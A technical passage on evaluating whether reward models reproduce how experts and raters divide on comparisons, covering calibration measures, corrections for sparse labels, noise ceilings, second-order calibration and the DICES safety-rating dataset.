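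A T of 2 spreads the model's probability further, and ECE improved, so the model must have been too confident about the majority label to begin with. This doesn't fit Inoshita and Ueno's explanation that ECE penalises a model for spreading its probability as the raters do. For three simpler models trained on soft labels, the best T was about 0.7, which sharpened the predictions, and their JSD improved (from 0.527 to 0.470 in one case). The sharper predictions were therefore closer to the votes in all four cases, perhaps partly because three to five votes can cover only a few of the 28 emotions, however divided a larger group would be. Inoshita and Ueno's recommendation to report both ECE and JSD is still sensible, because a developer who saw only the ECE of their model would have thought that scaling had no downside.

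### Calibration to a correct answer

RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, mostly consists of prompts with four responses, one of which is correct. Thies and colleagues used it to test whether reward models are calibrated. They converted a model's scores for the four responses into each response's probability of being the best, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. They then pooled the probabilities of all four responses over all prompts and computed ECE with ten bins.

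Reward models with a low ECE also tended to rank high on the benchmark's leaderboard. This relationship was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest in mathematics and following precise instructions. It is unclear how the paper converts a standard reward model's scores into probabilities. One should exponentiate the scores and then divide each result by their sum, but the formula in the paper's appendix divides the scores themselves. Taken literally, it would turn scores of 2.00 and 1.15 into a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.70, and adding five to both scores would change the probability again. The notation may assume that the scores are already exponentiated.

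This kind of calibration is unrelated to expert disagreement. A prediction of 0.7 is calibrated here if the response turns out to be correct 70% of the time, and the remaining 30% reflects the model's uncertainty. A perfect model would give the correct response a probability of 1 on every prompt, whereas a model that perfectly reproduced expert labels would predict 0.7 on a comparison that divides specialists 7 to 3. A developer could therefore improve this kind of calibration without bringing the model's predictions any closer to how experts divide. The benchmark has a category of prompts with several correct answers, but Thies and colleagues left it out because it didn't fit their test.

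Exactly a quarter of the pooled responses are correct, so a model that gives every response a probability of 0.25 has an ECE of zero, even though it does not distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. The actual reward models evidently did not do this, given the correlation with accuracy, but the possibility is a reason not to report ECE alone.

### "Pairwise calibration" is an item-level measure

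Halpern and colleagues use the word "calibration" for a much stronger requirement. They call an ensemble of reward models ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (q − p)² ≤ ε

where q is the ensemble's weighted vote for A. The average is over prompts from a stated distribution and over pairs of responses that the original language model generates. This is the item-level squared error, so a model cannot pass by being right on average over many comparisons. The model that always predicts 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its ε cannot be lower than 0.04. A perfect score (an ε of zero) means that q equals p on essentially every comparison.

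The square root of ε gives a typical miss, which is 20 percentage points when ε is 0.04 and 10 when ε is 0.01. The result applies only to responses like those of the original language model. If later training makes the responses very different, the ensemble may no longer match the experts.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/ε is always sufficient. Halving the typical miss quadruples this size, though a smaller ensemble may be enough. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt when every p is known, so their training method aims only for a good approximation.

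It helps to check which meaning of calibration a paper uses. Thies and colleagues also define calibration for pairs, but they use the pooled meaning, which the constant prediction of 0.7 can satisfy.

Matching every pair doesn't guarantee the right distribution over longer rankings. In an example by Thies and colleagues, people are equally likely to rank three items in any of the six possible orders. A model gives a probability of 1/3 each to the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the others. It correctly predicts an even split on every pair, but it predicts that one person in six puts item 2 first, when the true figure is one in three. In their experiments on rankings of films and political parties, a method that was well calibrated on pairs became poorly calibrated when they converted its predictions into full rankings.

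### Entropy correlation and AUROC

Two weaker diagnostics test whether a model predicts more disagreement where experts disagree more. The first is *entropy correlation*, the correlation between predicted and observed entropy. Besides the ChaosNLI result given earlier, Singh and colleagues report it for a set of photographs with about 50 labels each. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels raised the correlation from 0.353 to 0.493, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

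The second is AUROC for detecting contested items. An evaluator decides which items count as contested, for example those on which at least 30% of experts disagree with the majority. AUROC is then the probability that a randomly chosen contested item has a higher predicted disagreement than a randomly chosen uncontested one, with ties counting half. Suppose two contested items have predicted disagreements of 0.9 and 0.4, and three uncontested items have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The contested item has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83.

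Both diagnostics depend on relative differences and ignore how large the predicted disagreement is. Like entropy itself, they also ignore which answer the model favours. The table returns to the comparisons with a p of 0.9 or 0.5, and counts the even splits as contested:

| Prediction where p = 0.9 | Prediction where p = 0.5 | ECE | Item-level squared error | Entropy correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
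| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.040 | undefined | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.095 | 0.009 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.285 | 0.119 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 1 | 1 |

The third model predicts near-unanimity where the experts split evenly, and the fourth predicts the wrong majority where the experts nearly all agree. Both models still score perfectly on the two diagnostics. The diagnostics do detect the constant prediction of 0.7, which ECE does not.

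AUROC is still reasonable for a developer who only wants to send the most contested comparisons to human reviewers, since only the order matters for that. A paper should state the threshold it uses to classify comparisons as contested, because the result depends on it. It should also state what the AUROC is meant to detect. Inoshita and Ueno's AUROC of 0.698, for example, measures how well the model's uncertainty identifies the model's errors against the majority label. A model could do this well and still be bad at finding items that divide people.

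They also correlate predicted uncertainty with disagreement by emotion category instead of by comment, and find a correlation of 0.489 on validation data and 0.336 on test data. Averaging by category can show which emotions raters disagree about more, but not which comments they disagree about. The validation correlation also uses only 23 categories, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.78.

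### What a correct share can still hide

Even if q equals p on every comparison, it doesn't show why the experts split. They may all be indifferent or form two firm camps, as in the earlier examples. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* with a Van Gogh painting: half its viewers may feel content and half sad, or every viewer may feel torn between the two. They study models that predict people's choices, not reward models, but the same problem arises for any predicted share.

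If each person holds one of several beliefs that influence the choice, making a single prediction for everyone lowers the average log score by the mutual information between belief and choice. The loss is 1 bit per label if half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B, and zero if every person is equally likely to choose either. Predicting separately for known groups, such as medical specialties, can recover part of the loss. If 80% of cardiologists and 50% of general practitioners prefer A, and the two groups are equally large, knowing a physician's specialty recovers only about 0.07 bits per label. The rest of the loss comes from differences within each specialty.

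The proposed model lists beliefs and estimates how common each one is and how the people who hold it would choose. One test used DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people from different demographic groups rated for safety. Ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller of two language models improved the match with the whole population, reducing the JSD from 0.046 to 0.028, but worsened it for the worst-predicted group, where the JSD rose from 0.132 to 0.149. The proposed method reduced both, to 0.013 and 0.078.

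Checking whether the listed beliefs are real is harder. In an artificial task, simulated raters picked objects by one of four known rules, and the method recovered the groups almost perfectly, including one with only 10% of the raters. With real people, different lists of beliefs can lead to the same predicted shares. For one painting, the model assigned 37% of viewers to a belief that favours sadness, though none of the people who labelled the painting had chosen sadness.

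The method also cannot determine whether its opening example contains two camps if it has only one choice per person and no informative group labels. The training objective includes a small penalty for each additional belief, so it would favour a single belief with a 50/50 split even if the two camps were real.

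## Measuring with few labels per comparison

Expert data usually has only one or two labels per comparison, so an evaluator can compare the model's prediction q with the vote share p̂ in those labels, but not with the underlying share p among experts. Even a perfect reward model then appears to make large errors, and some measures rank an overconfident model above a perfect one. An evaluator can correct the squared error, on average over many comparisons, by collecting a second independent label on each one, but not by collecting more comparisons with one label each.

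### How much error the raters add

Suppose n experts, drawn at random from the profession, label a comparison. The gap between the prediction and the vote share has two parts:

q − p̂ = (q − p) + (p − p̂)

The first part is the model's error, and the second comes from which experts happened to be asked. Squaring the sum gives (q − p)², (p − p̂)² and a cross term, 2(q − p)(p − p̂). The cross term averages zero because p̂ equals p on average, and the average of (p − p̂)² is the variance of a vote share, p(1 − p)/n. Therefore

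E[(q − p̂)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

where E stands for the average over random draws of experts. The table gives the second term for a comparison with a p of 0.7. Its square root is the typical miss that a perfect model would appear to make.

| Experts n | Added squared error | Apparent miss of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 46 points |
| 2 | 0.105 | 32 points |
| 3 | 0.07 | 26 points |
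| 10 | 0.021 | 14 points |
| 123 | 0.0017 | 4 points |

The last row uses the number of people who rated each conversation in one part of DICES, far more than any expert panel is likely to have.

Halpern and colleagues prove the same result for the average over a whole dataset. The expected squared error against the vote shares is the true error plus a constant C, which depends on the comparisons and the number of raters but not on the reward model. Training a model to minimise the error against vote shares is therefore still sound. Their guarantee for learning from a finite dataset tightens as the number of comparisons grows, but it applies to the sum of the true error and C, so adding comparisons makes the estimate of this sum more precise without separating the true error from C.

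C differs between datasets, so equally good models can get different scores. Suppose two experts label each comparison in two datasets. In the first, experts split 70 to 30 on every comparison and the reward model predicts exactly that, for an expected score of 0.105. In the second, experts split 95 to 5 and the model predicts 75 to 25. Its expected score is 0.04 + 0.024, or 0.064, so the model that is off by 20 points gets a better (lower) score than the one that is exactly right. Comparing a model's error in two medical specialties has the same problem if experts disagree more in one than in the other.

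With more than two options, the added error can be larger. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) gives the expected squared error of a perfect prediction against a single label as 1 − Σp_c², where p_c is the share of raters who choose label c. If 50% of experts prefer A, 30% prefer B and 20% report a tie, the expected error is 0.62. Averaging n independent labels divides this error by n.

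### Single labels can favour the wrong model

Squared error at least ranks models correctly on average, but Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) does not. Suppose p, the share of experts who choose A, is 0.7, and one randomly drawn expert supplies the label. If the label is A, the JSD is 0.169 bits for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.108 bits for a prediction of 0.8. If the label is B, the values are 0.493 and 0.610 bits. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an expected JSD of 0.266 bits for the correct prediction and 0.259 bits for the overconfident one, so the overconfident prediction gets the better score.

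| Expected score against one label, with p = 0.7 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Cross-entropy, bits | 0.881 | 0.922 | 1.103 | infinite |
| JSD, bits | 0.266 | 0.259 | 0.264 | 0.300 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.499 | 0.464 | 0.421 | 0.300 |
| Total variation | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.340 | 0.300 |

The expected JSD is lowest at a q of about 0.82. The square root of JSD is much worse, because its expected value is lowest at a q of 1, as is that of total variation. An evaluator who used either of these on single labels would conclude that the best reward model is one that never predicts disagreement. A second label reduces the problem for JSD but doesn't remove it. When q is compared with the vote share of two experts, a prediction of 0.8 still has a slightly lower expected JSD (0.139) than a prediction of 0.7 (0.140).

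These measures fail because they treat a single vote as if every expert had voted that way, and the average distance to many such votes differs from the distance to their average. Cross-entropy avoids this because it is linear in the votes, which is also why seven separate records for A and three for B train a model the same way as a soft label of 0.7 for A. Cross-entropy and squared error are proper scoring rules, meaning their expected value is best when the prediction equals p, and this holds for any number of labels.

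A ranking that is correct on average can still be wrong in a small test. If p is 0.7 on every comparison, a prediction of 0.8 has a lower squared error than a prediction of 0.7 whenever more than 75% of the labels are A. The probability of this is about 11% with 100 comparisons and well under 0.1% with 1,000.

### Two worlds that look the same

A proper score does not give the distance between q and p. To see why, imagine two worlds in which A is always the shorter of two answers:

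- In the *split* world, 70% of experts prefer the shorter answer on every comparison.
- In the *unanimous* world, all experts agree on each comparison. They prefer the shorter answer on 70% of the comparisons and the longer one on the other 30%, but nothing the reward model can detect in the text indicates which.

The reward model predicts 0.7 on every comparison in both worlds. These predictions are exactly right in the split world, but in the unanimous world they are off by 30 percentage points on most comparisons and by 70 on the rest, for an average squared error of 0.21.

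If one expert labels each comparison, each label is A with probability 0.7 in both worlds, so collecting more comparisons would not help tell them apart. In both, the model has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and an expected cross-entropy of 0.881 bits, and it is perfectly calibrated. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with coins. A model may predict heads with a probability of 50% because it has identified the coin as fair, or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. The paper cites an earlier theorem by Barber that one cannot in general determine from single labels how close a prediction is to the true probability without making assumptions about that probability.

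A second expert separates the worlds immediately. Two independent experts disagree on 42% of the comparisons in the split world and on none in the unanimous world. To turn this into a measure of the model's error, code a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, call the two votes y₁ and y₂, and compute (q − y₁)(q − y₂) for each comparison:

| The two votes | Product at q = 0.7 | Frequency in the split world | Frequency in the unanimous world |
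|---|---|---|---|
| Both for A | 0.09 | 49% | 70% |
| One for each | −0.21 | 42% | 0% |
| Both for B | 0.49 | 9% | 30% |
| Average product | | 0 | 0.21 |

The averages equal the true squared errors. This holds for any q and p because, when two quantities are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. Both q − y₁ and q − y₂ average q − p, so their product averages (q − p)². Squaring q − y₁ instead multiplies the vote's random error by itself, which adds p(1 − p) to the average.

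In the split world, the product has a standard deviation of 0.21, so its average over 1,000 doubly labelled comparisons has a standard error of 0.21/√1000, or about 0.007. The unanimous world's value is about 30 standard errors away. Small misses are harder to detect because squaring shrinks them. A typical miss of 10 points has a squared error of only 0.01, and it takes about 1,800 doubly labelled comparisons for that to be twice the standard error.

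### Using the estimate

With n independent labels per comparison, the corresponding estimate is

(q − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

On average, the subtracted term equals the error that the raters add. If a reward model predicts 0.9 for A and seven of ten experts choose A, the uncorrected squared error is 0.04, the correction is 0.21/9, or 0.023, and the estimate is 0.017. With two labels, the formula gives the same values as the product. It doesn't work with one label because it would require dividing by zero.

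For several unordered labels, the evaluator adds up the products over the labels. The sum simplifies to Σq_c², minus the predicted shares of the two experts' labels, plus 1 if those labels match. For ratings, the evaluator can instead apply the product to each cumulative share, such as the share of experts who give a 3 or lower, and add up the results. Like Wasserstein distance, this accounts for the order of the ratings, but it squares each difference.

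No such correction exists for KL or total variation. With n labels on a comparison, a function of p has an unbiased estimate only if it is a polynomial of degree n or less. Squared error is a polynomial of degree 2, so two labels suffice. KL contains a logarithm and total variation an absolute value, so neither is a polynomial, and some bias remains with any number of raters, though it shrinks as n grows. This is a practical reason to prefer squared error for expert data, even where another measure would better reflect how much an error matters.

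The estimate is meaningful only as an average. Its value for a single comparison is often negative, and replacing negative values with zero would introduce a new bias. In the split world, doing so would raise a perfect model's average from 0 to 0.088. A slightly negative average over the whole dataset is also unsurprising, and evaluators should report it unchanged.

Grouping comparisons by how much the experts disagreed can mislead for a similar reason. In the split world, 84% of the pairs of votes that agree favour A, so a perfect prediction of 0.7 looks too low. Among the pairs that disagree, exactly half the votes favour A, so the same prediction looks too high. Both apparent errors come from using the same votes to sort the comparisons and to score the predictions. With three or more experts, the evaluator can avoid this by sorting with one or more experts' votes and scoring only with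 the rest.

A project may also ask a third expert to label a comparison only when the first two disagree. If an evaluator then applies the formula with n = 2 to the comparisons that have two labels and n = 3 to the others, the average for a perfect model in the split world is 0.059 instead of 0, because the formula assumes that the number of labels does not depend on what the labels are. Using only the first two labels on every comparison restores the correct average but discards the third expert's labels.

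### When experts are not independent

Experts who confer before voting make a reward model look worse than it is. Suppose the second expert copies the first on a fraction c of the comparisons and judges the rest independently. The average product is then

(q − p)² + c·p(1 − p)

When p is 0.7, a second expert who copies the first on half the comparisons adds 0.105, the same amount that comparing q directly with the vote share of two independent experts would add. If the second expert always copies the first, the second label adds no information, and the votes in the split world are indistinguishable from those in the unanimous world.

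Adjudication, in which experts settle their differences or a senior colleague decides, has the same effect if the dataset stores the final label for both experts. The evaluator therefore needs the votes cast before adjudication. Experts can still withdraw their own mistakes if each reviews their labels alone, unlike the raters in VariErr, because the labels then stay independent.

Pairing experts deliberately can produce the opposite error. In the earlier example, 80% of cardiologists and 50% of general practitioners prefer A, and there are equal numbers of both, so p is 0.65. If every comparison gets one label from each specialty, a model with a q of 0.65 has an average product of (0.65 − 0.8)(0.65 − 0.5), or −0.0225, and a model with a true squared error of 0.0225 has an average product of zero. Drawing both experts at random from the whole population avoids this, as does collecting two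 labels from each specialty and estimating the error for each specialty separately.

Using the same two experts for the whole dataset creates a different problem. Suppose 70% of specialists always prefer the shorter answer and 30% always prefer the longer one, so p is 0.7 on every comparison. If two randomly chosen specialists label all 1,000 comparisons, they cast the same pair of votes every time. The average product is 0.09 if both like short answers, −0.21 if they differ and 0.49 if both like long ones. Averaging over all possible pairs of specialists would give the correct value, but no single pair does. The true standard error is 0.21, and the calculation that gave 0.007 does not apply. Real experts are less rigid, but a standard error based only on the number of comparisons will still be too small if a few people supplied most of the labels. It helps to have many experts who each label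 a modest number of comparisons, and to record who labelled what.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, also warn that adding examples does not generally remove bias from a fixed set of raters. But they aim to measure calibration against a single unobserved true answer, such as whether a patient has a disease. Suppose a rater says "yes" in 80% of cases where the true answer is yes and 10% of cases where it is no. If 52% of the rater's answers are "yes", the true answer is yes in (0.52 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 60%, of cases. When the rater's two rates are unknown, Hanada and Futami estimate them from the joint answers of several raters.

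The method assumes that raters are independent given the *true answer* and the model's score, which is much stronger than assuming independence given the comparison. This assumption fails if some cases are harder than others, because raters will then tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The method also counts every minority vote as an error. It may therefore suit questions about a correct dose, but it would discard the disagreement over whether a rare side effect belongs in the answer.

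### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is the score that a perfect predictor could expect, given how few raters labelled each item. Researchers often approximate it with a split-half comparison. They randomly divide each item's raters into two groups, measure the distance between the groups' vote shares, and average the result over several random divisions. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* does this with ten random divisions, using excerpts that have at least three labels. Trained student assistants, four or five per batch, had labelled each excerpt by the kind of solidarity or anti-solidarity it expressed towards migrants.

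| Average total variation | Ten detailed labels | Four broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| One group of assistants and another | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Votes of three language models and the assistants | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Single language models and the assistants | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Model predictions shuffled across excerpts | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The first row shows that two groups of assistants were almost as far apart as the three models were from the assistants (0.49). Much of that 0.49 must therefore come from having so few raters, so it doesn't by itself show that the models reproduced the assistants' judgments very badly. On the four broad labels, the gap is wider (0.19 versus 0.32), so errors by the models could account for more of the distance.

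The study calls the human figure a baseline, which is more accurate than calling it a ceiling. Both halves of a split are small samples, whereas a perfect predictor has no sampling error of its own and faces the votes of the whole panel. For squared error, the expected distance between two halves is four times that of a perfect predictor from the full panel. The difference is smaller but still large for total variation, as the values for four raters and a p of 0.7 show:

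| | Two raters against the other two | Perfect prediction against all four |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.21 | 0.053 |
| Total variation | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The three models' 0.49 may therefore be much further from the best attainable score than the human figure of 0.45 suggests. It is also not strong evidence for the study's conclusion that the models disagree in the way people do, because some of the improvement from 0.58 to 0.49 would be expected from averaging alone. Under total variation, the average of several predictions is always at least as close to the assistants' votes as the individual predictions are on average.

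Models can also beat a human baseline. The same study compared each assistant's labels with the consensus of the others, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight. On the ten detailed labels, the assistants scored 0.48 on one test set and 0.30 on a second, mostly older one, while GPT-5 scored 0.50 and 0.34. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 understands the debates better than the assistants do, because a model can beat a human baseline without predicting any of the disagreement. If 70% of experts prefer A, a randomly chosen expert agrees with the majority 70% of the time, but a model that always chooses the majority's answer agrees every time.

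For squared error, an evaluator can estimate the actual ceiling without splitting the panel by averaging p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) across comparisons. This is the same term that the corrected estimate subtracts. When the target is a single label, the ceiling is the irreducible part of the Brier score, which is half the rate at which two independent experts disagree.

The ceiling for accuracy is harder to estimate. If a random expert supplies each label, the highest possible accuracy is the average, across comparisons, of the larger of p and 1 − p. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, study the corresponding minimum error rate. Using the minority's share of the observed votes underestimates this rate on average, because small panels are often unanimous by chance. If p is 0.7 for every comparison, the true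 minimum error rate is 0.30, but the minority's average share is 0 with one rater, 0.21 with two or three, and 0.29 with ten. An evaluator with two experts per comparison would therefore put the ceiling at 79% accuracy when it is really 70%, and might spend months trying to improve a model that has already reached it.

Ushio and colleagues prove that the limit on this bias depends on n, the number of raters per item, and not on the number of items. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n where there is a clear majority, but only in proportion to 1/√n near an even split. For 10,000 photographs sorted into two classes, with about 50 labels each, they show that the bias can't exceed 0.003, compared with an earlier guarantee of 0.557. Clear majorities were far more common among those photographs than they would be among contested preferences.

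They also show that a calibrated model's predictions are not a safe substitute for p. In the unanimous world, using the constant prediction of 0.7 as p would give a maximum accuracy of 70%, but a model that could tell the comparisons apart would reach 100%.

A ceiling also applies only to labels collected in the same way. For the same photographs, the estimated minimum error rate was higher than the error rate an existing model had achieved. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to the labelling conditions. The people who supplied the 50 labels saw shrunken images, but the model was tested against the original labels, which effectively came from the full-sized ones. In the same way, physicians who judge answers from memory might disagree more than physicians who can look things up, and a ceiling computed from the first group would then be too low for a model tested against the second group's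 labels.

### Models that predict a second opinion

Pairs of labels can also teach a model to estimate its own error. Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict two people's answers to the same question, showing it the first answer before it predicts the second. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material.

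In the split world, seeing that one expert chose A reveals nothing new, and the probability that a second expert chooses A is still 0.7. In the unanimous world, it rises to 1. Let q be the first prediction and q′ the prediction for a second A after seeing a first one. The model's estimate of its average squared error is then

v = q(q′ − q)

which is 0.7 × 0, or 0, in the split world and 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, in the unanimous one. These are the correct values. Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if, among the items it cannot tell apart, q equals the average of p and v equals the variance of p. They prove that a model has this property exactly when its predictions for pairs of answers are calibrated in the ordinary sense.

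The estimate v also gives a range for p. At most 5% of the items with a given v can have a p that differs from q by √(v/0.05) or more. With a v of 0.002 this limit is 20 percentage points, but with a v of 0.21 it is over 200, which is useless. The guarantee applies to a large group of items and does not identify which ones fall outside the range.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about 50 labels each. They pretrained the model on other photographs with three labels each, then trained it on random pairs of labels for half the CIFAR-10H images. On the other half, they compared its estimated errors with the actual errors, measured against the full set of labels. They also made a harder version of the task by adding classes and scrambling the pixels in the middle of each image.

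| Method | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The two methods predicted the label distribution about equally well, but training on pairs made the model's estimate of its own error far more accurate. On the harder task, the ensemble's actual error almost tripled, yet its members disagreed no more than before and its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03. An evaluator who had only the disagreement and the calibration error would not have noticed that the predictions had become much worse.

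This is good evidence that pairs contain information that ensembles miss, but the raters were not experts, and nearly all of them agreed on many images. Some of the models trained on pairs produced negative error estimates, which the researchers discouraged with an extra penalty during training.

Developers can also benefit from pairs without training a reward model in this way. Johnson and colleagues describe a correction for any existing model that predicts a binary label and estimates its own error, however poorly. The correction computes (q − y₁)(q − y₂) for each item in a separate, doubly labelled set, divides each product by the model's error estimate, and uses an upper confidence limit on the average to widen or narrow the stated ranges. The guarantee holds however p varies across items, but it needs a lot of data, and their illustration uses a million pairs. With 1,000 pairs from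 the split world and a constant error estimate, even a simplified version of the calculation would guarantee only that the model misses by about 47 points or more on at most 5% of comparisons, even though the model is perfect.

With more than two labels per comparison, we can learn more about how p varies. Suppose a model always predicts 0.7, and pairs of labels show that p has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04. This would be true if p were 0.9 on half the comparisons and 0.5 on the other half. It would also be true if experts were unanimous for A on 31% of the comparisons and split about 57 to 43 on the rest. No number of pairs can distinguish these cases. With three labels per comparison, a two-to-one vote for A would occur 30.9% of the time in the first case and 28.9% in the second, so a few thousand comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish them.

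*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the theory to any number of labels, k. The model outputs a distribution of possible values of p for each group of items it can't tell apart. The test measures the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and the distribution of vote shares among k raters. If the distance is at most ε, the model's estimate of the average of pⁱ is off by at most iε/2, for any i up to k. With an ε of 0.02, for example, the average of p is off by at most 0.01 and the average of p² by at most 0.02. The first average requires one label per item and the second requires two, so expert data with two labels per item can support claims about the mean and variance of p but not the full shape of its distribution.

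### More raters or more comparisons

An evaluator who can collect 2,000 expert labels could get one for each of 2,000 comparisons or ten for each of 200. The better choice depends on whether the goal is to rank reward models or to measure how far one of them is from p.

With a fixed number of labels, collecting one per comparison is the best way to rank two models by squared error or cross-entropy. The difference between the two models' scores is linear in the labels, so ten labels reduce labeling noise equally whether they are all on one comparison or spread over ten. Spreading them over ten also reduces the noise from the selection of comparisons. The two plans are equally precise only if the expected difference between the models' scores is the same on every comparison.

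Measuring the distance to p requires at least two labels per comparison. The next table gives the standard error of the corrected squared error for two invented reward models that always predict 0.7. For the first, p is 0.7 on every comparison, so its true squared error is 0. For the second, p is 0.7 on 80% of the comparisons and 0.2 on the rest, so its true squared error is 0.05.

| Labels per comparison | Comparisons | Standard error, perfect model | Standard error, uneven model |
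|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | cannot be estimated | cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0066 | 0.0081 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.0038 | 0.0070 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0022 | 0.0084 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0109 |

For the perfect model, more labels per comparison are always better, because the comparisons are all alike and the only noise comes from the votes. For the uneven model, four labels are best, because the result also depends on how many badly predicted comparisons the test includes. Real reward models are presumably more like the uneven one. Two labels are only slightly worse than four for that model, and using fewer labels per comparison leaves room for more comparisons, which can cover more topics, so two to five labels per comparison is a sensible default. The calculation assumes that every label costs the same and that different experts label different comparisons. If finding experts is the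 main expense, the number of distinct experts can matter more than either quantity in the table.

Training data may call for a different division of labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H photographs, varied the number of labels per photograph from 5 to 50, and measured cross-entropy against the full label distributions of other photographs. A classifier trained on vote shares scored 0.586 with 5 labels and 0.563 with 50, so ten times as many labels helped only slightly. A classifier trained on individual votes, with one vote per photograph in each pass through the data, scored 0.565 with 5 labels and 0.524 with 50.

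This experiment kept the number of photographs fixed, so it doesn't show what the extra labels would have achieved on new photographs. It also used only five training runs per setting, and the classifier trained on vote shares did better with 25 labels than with 50. Still, it suggests that a developer can train on comparisons with few labels each and save most of the repeated labels for the test set, where a second label makes it possible to estimate the distance between q and p.

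## Datasets with many raters, including DICES and PRISM

Measuring how closely a reward model matches p on each item requires several people to have rated that item. A dataset's total number of raters is a poor guide to whether it meets this requirement. In one part of DICES, more than a hundred people rated every conversation, whereas the 1,500 raters in PRISM each rated different conversations. Nearly all the raters in these and similar public datasets are crowdworkers or members of the public, so the datasets are most useful for trying out methods before applying them to the much sparser votes of professionals.

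### DICES: a hundred judgments of one reply

Google researchers built DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) to study how people differ over what is safe for a chatbot to say. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters read the conversations and judged the chatbot's last reply in each.

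DICES has two parts. For DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. After 19 of them were excluded for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings. For DICES-990, 173 people in the United States and India each rated some of the 990 conversations, giving each conversation 60 to 70 ratings.

Raters answered 16 safety questions in the smaller set and 24 in the larger one. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand. The possible answers were "No", "Yes" and "Unsure". A rater's overall judgment is "unsafe" if any answer is "Yes", "unsure" if there is no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and "safe" otherwise. In DICES-350, about 60% of the overall judgments are "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

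The rule magnifies small mistakes. If raters wrongly answered "Yes" to 2% of the questions at random, they would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. An evaluator can avoid this by using the answers to a single question, which are also in the dataset.

With 104 ratings, sampling error is minor, but the choice of raters can matter more. Some of the 19 excluded raters had given every conversation the same label. If all 19 had called everything safe, including them would raise a conversation's "safe" share from 50% to 58%. Nearly half of the remaining 104 are Generation Z, so their vote share isn't an estimate for American adults in general unless the evaluator reweights it.

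DICES-350 also has labels from trust-and-safety experts, in-house staff who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each conversation and a pool of five experts then verified the label, so the dataset has one expert label per conversation rather than the share of experts who chose each label. The verifiers' opinions would not count as independent votes, because they were checking a colleague's answer. DICES-990 has no expert safety labels.

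The experts' label differs from the crowd's majority label in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The crowd was more lenient even though a single "Yes" to any of 16 questions counted as rating a reply unsafe. These conversations are not typical, since the researchers selected them so that about half already had an "unsafe" label. Still, the crowd's distribution is a poor substitute for the experts', because a reward model that reproduced it perfectly would favour the label the experts rejected in about a third of these conversations.

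### What a reward model test on DICES must assume

A DICES item fits the input of a reward model: the conversation so far is the prompt, and the last reply is the response. The output is harder to use. Raters judged one reply by itself, so there is no second score to subtract. The evaluator has to convert a single score r into a predicted share of "safe" judgments, for example with

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(ar + b))

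where a and b are constants fitted to some of the conversations and tested on the others. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, a reply with a score of 1.2 gets a q of 0.85, and one with a score of −0.3 gets 0.55.

This conversion assumes that a score means the same thing in every conversation. Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure this, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Adding five to the scores of all responses to one prompt would leave the training loss unchanged, but it would push q for that conversation close to 1. A single b can't correct shifts that differ between conversations. A reward model could therefore do badly on DICES because of shifts that never affect its comparisons of responses to the same prompt.

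The evaluator must also assume that the score measures safety. A reward model trained on general preferences may give a low score to a dull but harmless reply that DICES raters would call safe. The treatment of "unsure" judgments matters less, since the average "safe" share is about 65% if they are left out and about 63% if they are divided equally between "safe" and "unsafe".

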